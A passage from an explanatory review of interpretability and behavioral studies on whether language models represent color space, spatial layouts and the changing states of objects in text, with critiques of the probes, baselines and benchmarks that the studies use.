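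A simpler explanation for the linear map's better results on warm colors may be that English uses "green" and "blue" for large regions of the chart. Chips with the same names get the same input, so no map can tell them apart. This can't explain why warm color words also did better on average in the RSA. Abdou and colleagues found that RSA scores were lower for words that appear in many fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", and higher for words that often modified a noun directly.

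Later studies, including one by Patel and Pavlick cited in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, also decoded color coordinates from models that predict the next word. Matching color distances remained harder. *Color Me Correctly* (2025) compared text embeddings of eleven basic color terms with six color spaces, including CIELAB with CIEDE2000, and found only weak correlations with each, although the embeddings clustered by hue.

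### Matching colors without their names

Researchers can also ask a model to judge how similar colors are, as they ask people. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. When they described the colors by hex codes, which web pages use to specify amounts of red, green and blue, GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.84. A map of the ratings showed the color wheel, a closed cycle like the months.

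A model could compute such ratings from the codes, so the researchers replaced each code with the nearest standard color name. The correlation was still 0.79. It was 0.77 when GPT-4 saw images of the colors. When GPT-4 saw only the words that people associate with each color, the correlation fell to 0.53, which suggests that these associations contain much of the information but not all of it.

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, examined what a high correlation misses. In their data, 426 people with typical color vision and 257 with red-green color blindness rated pairs of colors from a set of 93 on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from hex codes.

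An ordinary correlation assumes that the red in one table is the red in the other. Kawakita and colleagues removed the labels and let an algorithm work out which color corresponds to which, using only the distances. It looks for the matching weights Γ that minimize

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² · Γᵢₖ · Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the difference people reported between colors i and j, D′ₖₗ is the difference GPT-4 reported between k and l, and Γᵢₖ is the weight on matching i with k. The sum is large if two colors that look alike to people are matched with two that GPT-4 rated as very different. Because the search can get stuck in a poor solution, the researchers ran it 500 times and kept the result with the lowest sum. They used the labels only afterward, to count the correct matches.

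These are the results for each table against that of people with typical color vision:

| Compared with people with typical color vision | Correlation (Spearman) | Colors matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB (CIEDE2000) | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| People with red-green color blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |
| Chance | 0 | 1.1% |

Matching is harder because it requires distinguishing similar colors. Suppose a model places three reds far from three blues but assigns arbitrary distances within each group. Its distances will correlate highly with people's because most of the variation is between the groups, much as country labels alone gave a near-perfect score for latitude. But the algorithm will often mismatch colors within a group, since the distances there are arbitrary. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* applied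 the method to materials and found the same pattern, with visual judgments and verbal descriptions agreeing on broad categories but not matching item by item.

A low matching rate can understate how similar two structures are. If 93 hues were evenly spaced around a circle, every rotation would fit equally well, and a match that was off by one position would score zero. GPT-3.5's errors were mostly small like this, since each color tended to be matched with a similar one.

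CIELAB's matches were far from correct. This may be partly because the algorithm compares the sizes of distances, while Spearman correlation uses only their order. People and GPT-4 both used a rating scale that ended at 7, so their largest differences bunch together at the top. CIEDE2000 distances between CIELAB colors have no such limit. Rescaling them to the distribution of the human ratings would show how much this matters. The scale limit can't explain the low matching rate for people with color blindness, who used the same scale as everyone else.

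GPT-4's impressive 91.4% result describes only the model's answers. Kawakita and colleagues point out that they had no access to GPT-4's internal vectors, so they don't know whether its representations have the same structure. A model can give humanlike ratings by recalling facts about hex codes and reasoning from them.

### Weak alignment with accurate classification

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) examined the activations of six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, one of which was also trained on images. The study used 8,521 plain color descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green", 21,364 more inventive ones in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night", and 122 Munsell chips.

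For each layer, they averaged the activations over each description's tokens and measured the distance d between every pair of descriptions. They converted the distances to a table of similarities, exp(−d²/2σ²), with σ equal to the median distance. They made a second table from the CIELAB distances in the same way and compared the two by centered kernel alignment. This method subtracts the row and column averages from each table, scales both tables to the same overall size, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The score ranges from near 0 for unrelated tables to 1 for tables with the same pattern.

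The alignment with CIELAB was mostly between 0 and 0.2 and fell toward the final layers. Loyola and colleagues describe a peak in intermediate layers, but in their more detailed results it comes earlier for several models. In a test on English descriptions, Llama, Mistral and Qwen all aligned best at layer 0, which contains only the fixed vectors of the tokens. The best match with human color space in this test therefore came from something close to a static word embedding, and further processing weakened it.

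Alignment was much higher for English descriptions with a basic color term, such as "red" (0.31 to 0.41), than for those without one, such as "dull teal" (0.07 to 0.10).

The researchers compared the similarities among a set of colors described in one language with those for the same colors in another. This agreement between languages was higher, from about 0.15 to 0.7, and was generally strongest at layer 0 and weaker at the final layer. They conclude that the models learn a partly universal geometry of color language, not of color perception. Some of the early agreement may arise simply because related languages share many word fragments and color terms, so their descriptions start from similar vectors.

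Despite the weak alignment, a linear probe on layer 6 of Mistral-7B sorted descriptions into warm and cool colors with 96.7% accuracy. Both results can hold because a classifier needs only one direction in the activations, while alignment depends on all of them. Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for warm colors and 0 for cool ones, and the second reflects the length of the description:

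| Description | Activation |
|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) |
| Blue | (0, 0) |
| The orange of a ripe apricot | (1, 5) |
| The green of a pine forest | (0, 5) |

A probe that reads the first number classifies all four correctly. But red is 1 unit from blue and 5 units from orange, so the distances mostly reflect length and have little to do with how the colors look.

The classification task is also much easier than reproducing a color space. It has two answers, so guessing gets half of them right, and about 62% of the English descriptions contain a basic color term that nearly determines the answer. A probe on static embeddings might do almost as well, but Loyola and colleagues don't report one. The boundaries are debatable too. They count hue angles from 90 to 270 degrees as cool, which includes the pure yellow of a computer screen, at 103 degrees in CIELAB.

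Loyola and colleagues offer thin evidence for their claim that alignment nevertheless predicts how well a layer does on color tasks. Their main example is a correlation of 0.70 across layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It is one of 120 such correlations, of which 15 were statistically significant, when about 6 would be by chance. Mistral's alignment peaked at layer 0 in the detailed tests, while its accuracy was highest at layer 6.

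A probe tests whether activations contain information about color, while RSA and kernel alignment test whether color dominates the distances between activations. The second condition is much stronger, and a language model may not need to meet it, because it has to distinguish "red" from "blue" in many ways unrelated to how they look.

Researchers could combine the two methods by fitting a probe on some color words, keeping only the directions it uses, and running RSA on other color words within those directions. That would show whether the part of the activation that represents color has the same shape as human color space, without penalizing the model for everything else it represents.

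### Distances, names or judgments

Kawakita and colleagues' results cast doubt on using CIELAB as the target for these comparisons. CIELAB correlated with human ratings at 0.71, and GPT-4 was closer to those ratings than CIELAB was. A model that reproduced the human ratings perfectly would score only 0.71 against CIELAB, so a model could raise its score by moving away from the human ratings.

CIELAB still has the advantage of covering any color without a new survey. It works best for small differences, which industry designed and tested it to measure, so it suits tests of whether a model can distinguish similar shades. Direct ratings are the better target for testing whether a model organizes colors as people do, but they are expensive to collect because even the 93 colors in Kawakita and colleagues' study make 4,278 pairs.

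Naming categories are a third option and arguably the fairest for a model trained on text, since names are what the text contains. But they ignore differences between shades that share a name, and they vary with language. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for dark blue and light blue. Marjieh and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 to choose among 15 names for each of the 330 Munsell chips. In Russian, GPT-4 used "siniy" (dark blue) for 18 chips and "goluboy" (light blue) for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. It distinguished the two blues but placed the boundary between them differently. In English it called 46 chips turquoise, three times as many as people did.

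GPT-4 was worse at naming colors from CIELAB coordinates than from hex codes for the same colors. Part of its ability therefore depends on hex notation, which web pages often print next to color names.

The choice of target can also change which model looks best. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared eleven vision models with a system of 86 overlapping color categories, where a color can belong partly to "red" and partly to "dark red". The system is based on a survey of 2,496 people. When the researchers assigned each color to its single best category, the models were hard to tell apart. When they allowed partial membership, two models trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images led with 0.67, against at most 0.58 for the others. After they removed what CIELAB distance could explain, the lead grew to about 0.46 against 0.28. They warn against reducing humanlike color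 representation to a single score.

*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compared the colors that vision-language models chose for words with the consensus of human players. Models did well on "banana" and "pumpkin" but chose green for "wheat" and pink for "ruby". Some words on the list, such as "feminism", have no measurable color, so human consensus is the only standard for scoring them.

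People disagree even about the names of plain color chips. Abdou and colleagues found that the linear map did slightly worse on chips for which the 51 speakers used more varied names, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.17. If half of a group calls a chip blue and half calls it green, the chip has no single correct name, and a model that splits its answers evenly between the two matches the group better than one that always answers "blue". An average hides this disagreement, but scoring a model against the whole distribution of answers would capture it.

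Averaging also doesn't produce one standard for everyone. People with red-green color blindness aren't wrong about how colors look to them, yet only 7.5% of their colors matched those of people with typical vision. Mixing the two groups would give a table that describes neither. Unlike a benchmark for latitude, a benchmark for color therefore has to specify whose color space it uses.

The comparison also needs an estimate of how well people agree with one another. Marjieh and colleagues measured agreement in color naming with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when two ways of grouping the color chips agree only by chance and 1 when they are identical. GPT-4 scored 0.59 against English speakers recruited online. Other English speakers, from an earlier laboratory study, scored 0.73 to 0.75 against the same online group, depending on how they were asked for the names. On this measure, a model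 that scored 0.75 would agree with the online group as well as another group of people does, and there would be little reason to expect a higher score.

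## Spatial layouts described in text

Researchers can test whether a language model represents a layout by inventing a scene, such as a shelf with a cup to the left of a book, and scoring the model against it. The description determines the correct answer, and a short program can generate as many new scenes as the test needs. Unlike Cairo, a cup has no fixed location that the model could have memorized. The model may still have learned that cups are usually on tables rather than under them, but combining objects and relations at random can keep this from helping.

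### An order without distances

Suppose that a text states: "The cup is left of the book, and the book is left of the lamp." It follows that the cup is left of the lamp, so a rule links the facts in the scene. But the text doesn't determine how far apart the objects are. On a shelf 100 centimeters long, all of these positions fit it:

| Layout | Cup | Book | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 25 | 50 | 75 |
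| Cup and book close together | 5 | 10 | 90 |
| Book and lamp close together | 10 | 85 | 95 |

Now suppose a researcher places three objects at random on each of many such shelves, describes only their order and trains a probe to predict each object's position in centimeters. Even if the model extracted everything from the text, the probe could do no better than predict the average position for each rank, which is 25 for the leftmost object, 50 for the middle one and 75 for the rightmost. These predictions account for exactly half of the variance, so R² can't exceed 0.5. With n objects the limit is (n − 1)/(n + 1), or 0.8 for nine objects. The remaining error comes from what the description leaves out, but it still lowers the model's score.

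The researcher could instead assign the positions 0, 1 and 2. A perfect score is then possible, but the target includes even spacing, which the text doesn't specify. A fairer test scores only the relations that hold in every layout that fits the text. Some questions then have no definite answer. If the cup and the book are both left of the lamp, either could be further left, and a model should answer that the text doesn't determine which.

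Even a single spatial relation can be ambiguous. A ball "in front of the car" could be near the headlights or between the car and the speaker. Researchers therefore have to specify the frame of reference, or the "true" layout will be only one of several reasonable readings.

### Grid worlds with rotated directions

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, avoided vague descriptions by putting the layout itself in the prompt. Each world was a grid of zeros with a single 1, and the model had to name the position of the 1, such as "northeast" for the top right corner. They used 672 grids with up to eight rows and columns, and tested six spatial words (left, right, up, down, top and bottom) and eight compass directions. For colors, they used the RGB values of 367 named colors.

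Each prompt contained 20 labeled examples for the grids or about 60 for the colors, followed by a new case. The models, all trained only on text, were four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion.

A model might have seen labeled grids or color tables during training, so Patel and Pavlick also changed the worlds. In the rotated versions, they turned the compass by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so "north" could mean the right side of the grid and "south" the left. They rotated the color space in a similar way and swapped pairs such as left and right. This preserves the relations between the words but changes what each word refers to. In the random version, they assigned the words to positions at random, which also destroys the relations.

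They ran two kinds of test. One used new grids but words that appeared in the examples. The other used words from a part of the space that the examples left out, so a model might see examples of north, east and northeast and then have to name south or west. These are the shares of GPT-3's first answers that were correct:

| Test | Original world | Rotated | Random | Guessing among the relevant words |
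|---|---|---|---|---|
| New grids, spatial words | 45% | 44% | 16% | 16% |
| New grids, compass directions | 43% | 46% | 18% | 13% |
| New words, spatial | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| New words, compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| New words, colors | 23% | 21% | 11% | 0% |

The GPT-2 models mostly did no better than guessing on the grids. GPT-3 did about as well in rotated worlds as in the original ones, so its scores can't come from memorized pairs of grids and labels.

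A model could still succeed on new grids by finding the most similar example and copying its label, without knowing how north relates to south. The test with new words is more informative because, when "north" means the right side of the grid, a memorized link between "south" and the bottom gives the wrong answer. The model has to use the fact that south is opposite north, wherever north is. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table could hardly explain this kind of generalization. The rotated worlds show that GPT-3 had learned some of the structure connecting the words and could apply it to new positions after a few examples.

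The amount of structure is less clear, since GPT-3 still got about 70% of the new directions wrong. It could also have guessed among the words missing from the examples, which would be right 20% of the time if five words were missing. But that strategy should also have worked in the random worlds if they left out the same number of words, and GPT-3 scored only 8% there.

GPT-3 showed a more serious limitation when the examples contained only north, south, east and west and the new cases were the diagonals. Its accuracy was 12%, no better than guessing. If it had arranged the directions on a plane, it would probably have found northeast between north and east. It may have relied on a much simpler structure, such as which words are opposites. The examples, which had only four labels, may also have led it to rule out any other answer.

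The color result is also easy to overstate. Patel and Pavlick write that GPT-3 got over 40% of the colors right in this test, but their table gives 23%. The higher figure matches an easier test with examples from all over the color space. GPT-3's mistakes were still reasonable, since the color it named was on average 96 units from the correct one, compared with 175 for a random color name. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) accordingly limits its conclusion about the grid worlds to the narrow domain of spatial relations.

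### A perfect probe for the word "left"

Patel and Pavlick examined only the models' answers. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for layouts in the activations. They define a spatial world model as

W = ⟨ℝ³, O, S⟩

Here ℝ³ is three-dimensional space, O is a set of objects and S contains a position for each object. In one of the paper's examples, a cat is at the origin and a bag is at (1, 2, 0.5).

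They add two conditions on how a model should represent spatial relations. Opposite relations should point in opposite directions and unrelated ones should be at right angles, so that r(right) = −r(left) and r(left) · r(above) = 0. Relations should also add up, so that

r(above and left) ≈ r(above) + r(left)

Tehenan and colleagues explicitly leave distances out of their analysis. This avoids penalizing a model for lacking information that the text doesn't contain, but it also means their experiments test for much less than a full set of positions in ℝ³.

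They generated sentences of the form "The cup is above the table" from 61 household objects and six relations, keeping a tenth of the objects for testing. They then trained a linear probe to identify the relation from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at the last token before the period. The probe was 100% accurate at all three layers they tested, and a nonlinear probe did no better.

The perfect score says little about layouts, because the correct answer is a word in the sentence. Three sentences show the difference:

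| Sentence | Relation word | Position of the cup |
|---|---|---|
| The cup is to the left of the book | left | left of the book |
| The book is to the right of the cup | right | left of the book |
| The book is to the left of the cup | left | right of the book |

The probe's target is the middle column. The probe has to give different answers for the first two sentences, which describe the same layout, and the same answer for the first and third, which describe opposite layouts. A probe that detects only which relation word occurred would get a perfect score.

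Tehenan and colleagues report no word-level baseline. Averaged static embeddings would probably score close to 100% on this task, since the average includes the vector for "left" or "above". But the averages would be identical for the first and third sentences, which contain the same words in a different order. Predicting the last column would therefore be a much better test, and it would take almost no extra work because the researchers write the sentences.

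The geometry of the probe's directions is potentially more interesting than its accuracy. This table gives the angle by which each pair misses being exactly opposite at layer 24, first in the full activation space and then after principal component analysis reduced the space to a few dimensions:

| Pair | Full space | Reduced space |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 15° | 5° |
| Above and below | 63° | 12° |
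| In front and behind | 84° | 6° |

In the full space, only "left" and "right" are close to opposite. "In front" and "behind" are almost at right angles, as if they were unrelated, and look opposite only after the reduction, which can itself produce such a result. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but reducing them to their main component, the line along which they differ, puts them on opposite sides of zero at equal distances. Tehenan and colleagues reduced six directions to three dimensions, which doesn't force every pair apart in this way but can still exaggerate how opposite they are. Running the same analysis on six unrelated words would show by how much.

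The evidence for addition has the same weakness. The sum of the average activations for "above" and "left" had a cosine similarity with the average for the diagonal relation of 0.41 in the full space, but at least 0.99 in the reduced space. A sentence about something diagonally above and to the left also contains both words, so adding word vectors could produce some of this similarity even if the model doesn't represent the layout.

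Tehenan and colleagues also intervened on the model by adding the direction for a relation to the activation at the last token, then asking where the object was. The model named the added relation in 100 of 100 cases each for above, below and left, 79 for right, 62 for in front and 5 for behind. They suggest that "in front of" is harder because it spans several tokens, but "to the left of" also spans several and worked every time, and "behind" is a single word.

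The intervention shows that these directions can change the answer, but the direction for "left" might simply make the word "left" more likely. If it changes the cup's position in the model's representation of the layout, the model's other answers should change too. They should place the book to the right of the cup, and also place a lamp that is to the right of the book to the right of the cup.

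### Questions from another viewpoint

Behavioral tests can require models to work out such consequences. For *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MentalMap from 100 computer-generated houses. Because a simulator stores where everything is, they could derive the answers from the scene and write the same questions in eight languages. They tested thirteen models at six levels of difficulty, from stating simple facts about an object to writing out a graph of the scene.

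The models did worst at the fourth level, which requires a change of viewpoint. A lamp to the west of someone facing north is on their left, but it will be on their right once they turn to face south. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got about 89% of the simple object questions right in English and about 23% of the viewpoint questions. No model that scored above 40% on the simple questions in a given language scored even half as well on the viewpoint questions in that language. Replacing the sentences with structured text hardly helped GPT-4o, whose score rose from 32% to 34%, so its difficulty isn't mainly with English prose.

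Scores differ widely between the viewpoint tasks, which a single average doesn't show. GPT-4o got 77% on a check with two possible answers but 2% on working out directions after a rotation. Qwen2.5-7B got 90% on the same check in English but between 0 and 3% in most other languages, which suggests that it guesses out of habit rather than understands rotation.

Models can also describe a scene well and still fail to answer questions about it from another viewpoint. Qwen2.5-32B scored 96% (with partial credit) on writing English scene graphs and 15% on viewpoint questions. But the graphs record which objects exist and which objects contain others, so a model can write a good one without representing directions.

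Asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash to reason step by step raised its viewpoint score from 10% to 43%, but the same request lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16 points. A wrong answer given without step-by-step reasoning therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the necessary information. Pan and colleagues didn't test models trained for long reasoning, so their results may understate what the strongest models can do.

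Pan and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, without letting them take notes. People scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the limits of working memory. But the sample was small and skipped questions counted as wrong, so the zero partly reflects people giving up. The result also leaves some doubt about whether the descriptions contained enough information to work out the answers. Letting people draw the room would help settle this, and Pan and colleagues plan a version in which both people and models can take notes.

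### Furniture piled in the middle of the room

Another behavioral test is whether a model can distinguish a plausible room from an implausible one. In *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, Miura (2026) studied whether Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B could guide a robot's search for an object in a room. The ground truth came from floor plans of over 7,000 kitchens and bathrooms and from 3D scans of 880 furnished rooms.

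Miura wrote each room as a list of objects with their coordinates and sizes, then made copies in which he moved or swapped objects. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so he could check whether it gave the real layout a higher probability than the altered copy. Random guessing would pick the real layout 50% of the time. The comparison assumes only that the real layout is more plausible than the copy, not that it is the only correct one.

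For the kitchens in the floor plans, Qwen gave the real layout a higher probability than one with everything piled near the center in 96% of cases. But for the movable furniture in the scans, Qwen gave the pile a higher probability in 97% of offices and 91% of living rooms, and Gemma did so in over 70% of bedrooms, offices and living rooms.

Furniture piled in the middle of a room probably gets a high probability because its coordinates are very similar and repetitive numbers are easier to predict, not because the models represent such a layout as realistic. Miura compared real kitchens with kitchens that Qwen had generated and found support for this explanation. Rounding all coordinates to a 25-centimeter grid shrank the difference in their log-probabilities by over 90%. He also tested whether the models assign higher probability to objects that stand next to each other, and found that they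 don't.

Other changes to the text also had large effects. When Miura listed the objects in a kitchen alphabetically without changing their positions in the room, Qwen gave the sorted list the higher probability in 81% of cases. A model's probability for a layout therefore measures how predictable the text is, which depends only partly on how plausible the room is.

To isolate the geometry, Miura moved one object 10 centimeters, either along its wall or away from it. Both moves change the same coordinate pair, but only moving the object away from the wall leaves a gap behind a sink or counter. In kitchens, Qwen preferred the real layout to the altered copy in 89% of cases when the object had moved away from the wall and in 71% when it had moved along the wall. Gemma showed a similar difference, so both models are somewhat sensitive to whether objects touch the wall. In bathrooms the difference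 was close to zero, perhaps because the fixtures are so large relative to the room that most of them remain near a wall.

Miura then had the models generate rooms. The objects they chose suited the type of room, with rank correlations of 0.75 for Qwen and 0.67 for Gemma between generated and real frequencies. But the objects' distances from the walls didn't vary by room type the way they do in real rooms. In a simulated search, the generated positions reduced the area a robot would have to examine, but by less than a third as much as positions from real rooms did. The models had learned which objects belong in a bedroom much better than where those objects stand, as one would expect if they learned mostly from text that mentions beds and bedrooms together but rarely gives coordinates.

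### Whether decoding and correct answers go together

None of these studies both probed a model's activations and questioned it about the same scenes. The closest comparison is between two Llama models. Tehenan and colleagues' probe was perfect on the 3-billion-parameter model, while a slightly older 8-billion-parameter model scored 13% on Pan and colleagues' viewpoint questions in English.

These results are compatible because the probe recovers a relation that the text has just stated, while the viewpoint questions require the model to transform that relation. A model could keep every stated relation in its activations and still be unable to work out how they change with the viewpoint. DeepSeek's improvement with step-by-step reasoning fits this explanation, since the prompt added no facts about the room.

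A model can also answer correctly without representing a layout that could be decoded. If the text says that the cup is left of the book and the book is left of the lamp, the model can apply the rule that "left of" is transitive and conclude that the cup is left of the lamp, without assigning any of them a position.

To find out whether decoding and answering are related, researchers could generate chains of objects, train a probe on relations that the text implies but doesn't state, and ask the same model about those relations. Varying the wording would prevent the probe from relying on the word "left". If the model tended to answer wrongly on the scenes where the probe failed, even among chains of equal length, that would suggest the probe and the answers depend on the same information. If the errors were unrelated, even a high-scoring probe would be a poor guide to the model's spatial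 reasoning.

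## Tracking the state of objects through a text

When a text only describes a room, the objects stay in place. Stories, recipes and instructions also describe events that change some of the facts. If a character takes the only object out of a chest, the chest becomes empty, even if no sentence states this. The world state is the set of facts that hold at a given point in a text.

Researchers can write texts in which every event changes the world state by an exact rule, which brings this domain closer to physics than maps or colors. A planet's current state and the law of gravitation determine its next state. Here the current state s and the next event a determine the new state:

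sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The researchers know f because they chose it, so they can calculate the correct state after every sentence, not just the last. The rules of Othello also make it possible to calculate the correct state after every move, but Othello models see only lists of moves.

An invented example with three boxes begins, "The coin is in Box 1, the rope is in Box 2, and the lamp and the cup are in Box 3." Three kinds of operation can follow. PUT adds an object to a box, REMOVE takes an object out of a box, and MOVE transfers an object from one box to another.

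| Sentence | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Opening description) | coin | rope | lamp, cup |
| Put the pen into Box 2. | coin | rope, pen | lamp, cup |
| Remove the cup from Box 3. | coin | rope, pen | lamp |
| Move the coin from Box 1 to Box 2. | empty | rope, pen, coin | lamp |

Several shortcuts fail on this text. Repeating the opening description gives the wrong contents for all three boxes. Using only the last sentence that mentions Box 2 gives the coin but misses the rope and the pen. Listing every object ever placed in a box gives the right contents for Box 2, but wrongly keeps the coin in Box 1 and the cup in Box 3.

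### Beakers and text adventures

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for world states inside two small models, BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million). Each has an encoder, which turns the whole text into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the continuation. The encoder's vectors for the opening words can reflect later events, which is impossible in models that process text strictly from left to right, such as Llama.

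The researchers used two sources of text. Alchemy texts begin with a description of seven beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green"), followed by human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix the colored liquids. TextWorld generates text adventure games in which a player explores rooms, opens containers and picks things up. They fine-tuned the models to continue these texts, froze the encoder and trained a linear probe on its vectors.

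For Alchemy, the probe averages the vectors of the words that introduced a beaker and applies a linear map. It then selects the statement, such as "the first beaker has 3 red", whose encoding best matches the result. If the beaker's contents have changed, the probe has to recover the final contents from the vectors for words that describe the original contents.

These are the shares of beakers or other entities for which the probe got everything right, and the shares of texts for which it got the entire state right:

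| | Alchemy, beakers | Alchemy, entire state | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, entire state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Most frequent final state | 32.4% | 0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

T5's 14.3% for getting all seven beakers right is about what one would expect from its 75.5% for each beaker. If the probe's errors are independent, it would get all seven right 14% of the time.

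The comparison with the baselines is more worrying, because most instructions leave most beakers alone and assuming that nothing changed already gets 62.7% of beakers right. An error analysis for BART is more informative because it separates out the beakers that changed. The probe got about 55% of those right, while the no-change baseline gets none. However, 63% of all the probe's wrong answers were "empty", so a rule that marks a beaker as empty whenever an instruction mentions it might also do fairly well on changed beakers. The researchers don't report that baseline.

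Most of the information came from pretraining on general text. T5 without fine-tuning reached 74.1% on beakers, whereas the best network trained only on Alchemy reached 62.8%. In Alchemy, the information was local, since a probe that read the description of the wrong beaker did barely better than guessing the most frequent state. But in TextWorld, mentions of a randomly chosen different object worked almost as well as mentions of the right one.

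Because each beaker's state was in a known place in the encoding, Li, Nye and Andreas could edit it. They wrote pairs of texts that opened with the same description. The first text ended with an instruction that drained the first beaker, and the second with an instruction that drained the second beaker. They then replaced the part of the first text's encoding that described the second beaker with the corresponding part of the second text's encoding. Although no actual text would produce this mixture, the decoder should treat both beakers as empty and not generate instructions that use either if these vectors represent the beakers' contents.

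With the mixed encoding, T5's continuations were consistent with two empty beakers 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unmixed encodings. For BART, the figures were 58%, compared with 20% and 16%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the result as tentative evidence for an approximate representation of the state, which seems fair.

Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, reached a more negative conclusion with the same data and BART. For each of 100 texts, he gave the model a set of candidate next instructions, only some of which were possible in the current state (an empty beaker, for example, can't be drained). BART gave the highest probability to a possible instruction in 48% of cases, compared with about 46% for random choice. He concluded that such models are "either not capturing the world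 state or not using it".

BART could learn to do the test. When Toshniwal also trained it to write out the correct states, it chose a possible instruction in 70% to 74% of cases, depending on how he combined the two tasks. The difference in texts may partly explain why his results disagree with the beaker swap. Li, Nye and Andreas ran the swap on instructions that a program had generated from a template. A BART probe got 88% of beakers right on such instructions, compared with 75% on instructions written by people. The model may track a state well in formulaic text but too unreliably in ordinary English for that state to guide its predictions.

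### The box task and training on code

Kim and Schuster (2023) turned the problem into a behavioral test in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. The text describes what seven boxes contain and then lists up to 12 operations like the ones in the example, and the model has to state the contents of each box. The contents are arbitrary, so knowing what people usually keep in boxes doesn't help. Several operations can affect the same box, so the model often has to combine sentences from different parts of the text.

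A model can easily give the contents of a box that no operation affects by copying them from the opening description. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) therefore score these boxes separately from the ones that changed. This prevents a high average that comes mostly from unchanged objects, which was possible in Alchemy.

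Kim and Schuster tested Flan-T5, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and only the GPT-3.5 models, which OpenAI had pretrained on large amounts of code, could track the contents of the boxes. After they fine-tuned T5 on the task, it did better than trivial strategies, even with objects that were not in its training data or with longer lists of operations. They concluded that language models can learn to track entities, but that pretraining on text alone doesn't make this ability appear.

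GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than their exposure to code, so this comparison couldn't identify the cause. In the follow-up, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal tested open models from the Llama 2, Gemma and DeepSeek families and found that additional training on code improves tracking. One plausible reason is that programs constantly assign new values to variables, so predicting the next line often requires knowing a variable's current value. They also noticed that smaller models often left out boxes or ignored the required format, so some of the failures were not failures of tracking.

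### Looking for a running list

A model could answer a question about Box 2 in two ways. It could keep a list of what every box contains and update it after each sentence, or it could collect the relevant sentences only after the question about Box 2 appears. A correct answer doesn't show which method the model used.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) investigated this mainly in CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code, and in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. In the original task, the description "Box 1 contains the apple" begins with the same words as the question, "Box 1 contains the", so a model can answer by repeating whatever followed those words earlier. They first removed this additional shortcut by rewording the description as "The apple is in Box 1".

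They then trained two sets of linear probes on the activation at the last token of the question. For each of the 100 possible objects, a global probe predicts one of eight answers (the seven boxes or "nowhere"), and a local probe predicts whether the object is in the box that the question names. Both sets should succeed if the model keeps a running list, but only the local probes should succeed if it collects information just for the question. The researchers scored the probes only on objects that the text mentions, because the others are trivially absent.

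In CodeLlama, the global probes' accuracy stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached about 0.9 (chance is 0.5). The global probes therefore covered at most about a fifth of the distance from chance to a perfect score, and the local probes about four fifths. Other probes could detect which objects the text had mentioned, so the activation contained information about the objects, but that information was not grouped by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

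The figure of 0.9 makes the local probes look better than they are. Most mentioned objects are not in the box in question, so answering "no" every time also scores well above 0.5. In the three-box example, "no" is right for four of the five objects when the question is about Box 3. Tang and colleagues report two measures that show this problem. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there belonged there. These results are far better than guessing, but the probes still miss many objects and wrongly include others.

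A model might also keep a running list somewhere other than the last token. In Alchemy, each beaker's state was encoded in the words that described that beaker. The researchers therefore also probed the activation at the box number in each operation, where a model that updates its list would have to record the new contents. Those probes identified only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were actually there. In CodeLlama, the contents of a box become much easier to decode after a question about them.

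The model might still work through the operations in order after the question, one layer at a time. In the example, Box 2 contains first the rope, then the rope and the pen, then the rope, the pen and the coin. If the model reconstructed these states in sequence, the early contents should be most readable in early layers and the final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues trained probes for every intermediate state and examined only texts on which the model had answered correctly. The probes read the earlier states best in roughly the same layers as the final state, but less accurately, as one would expect if the earlier states only share some objects with it.

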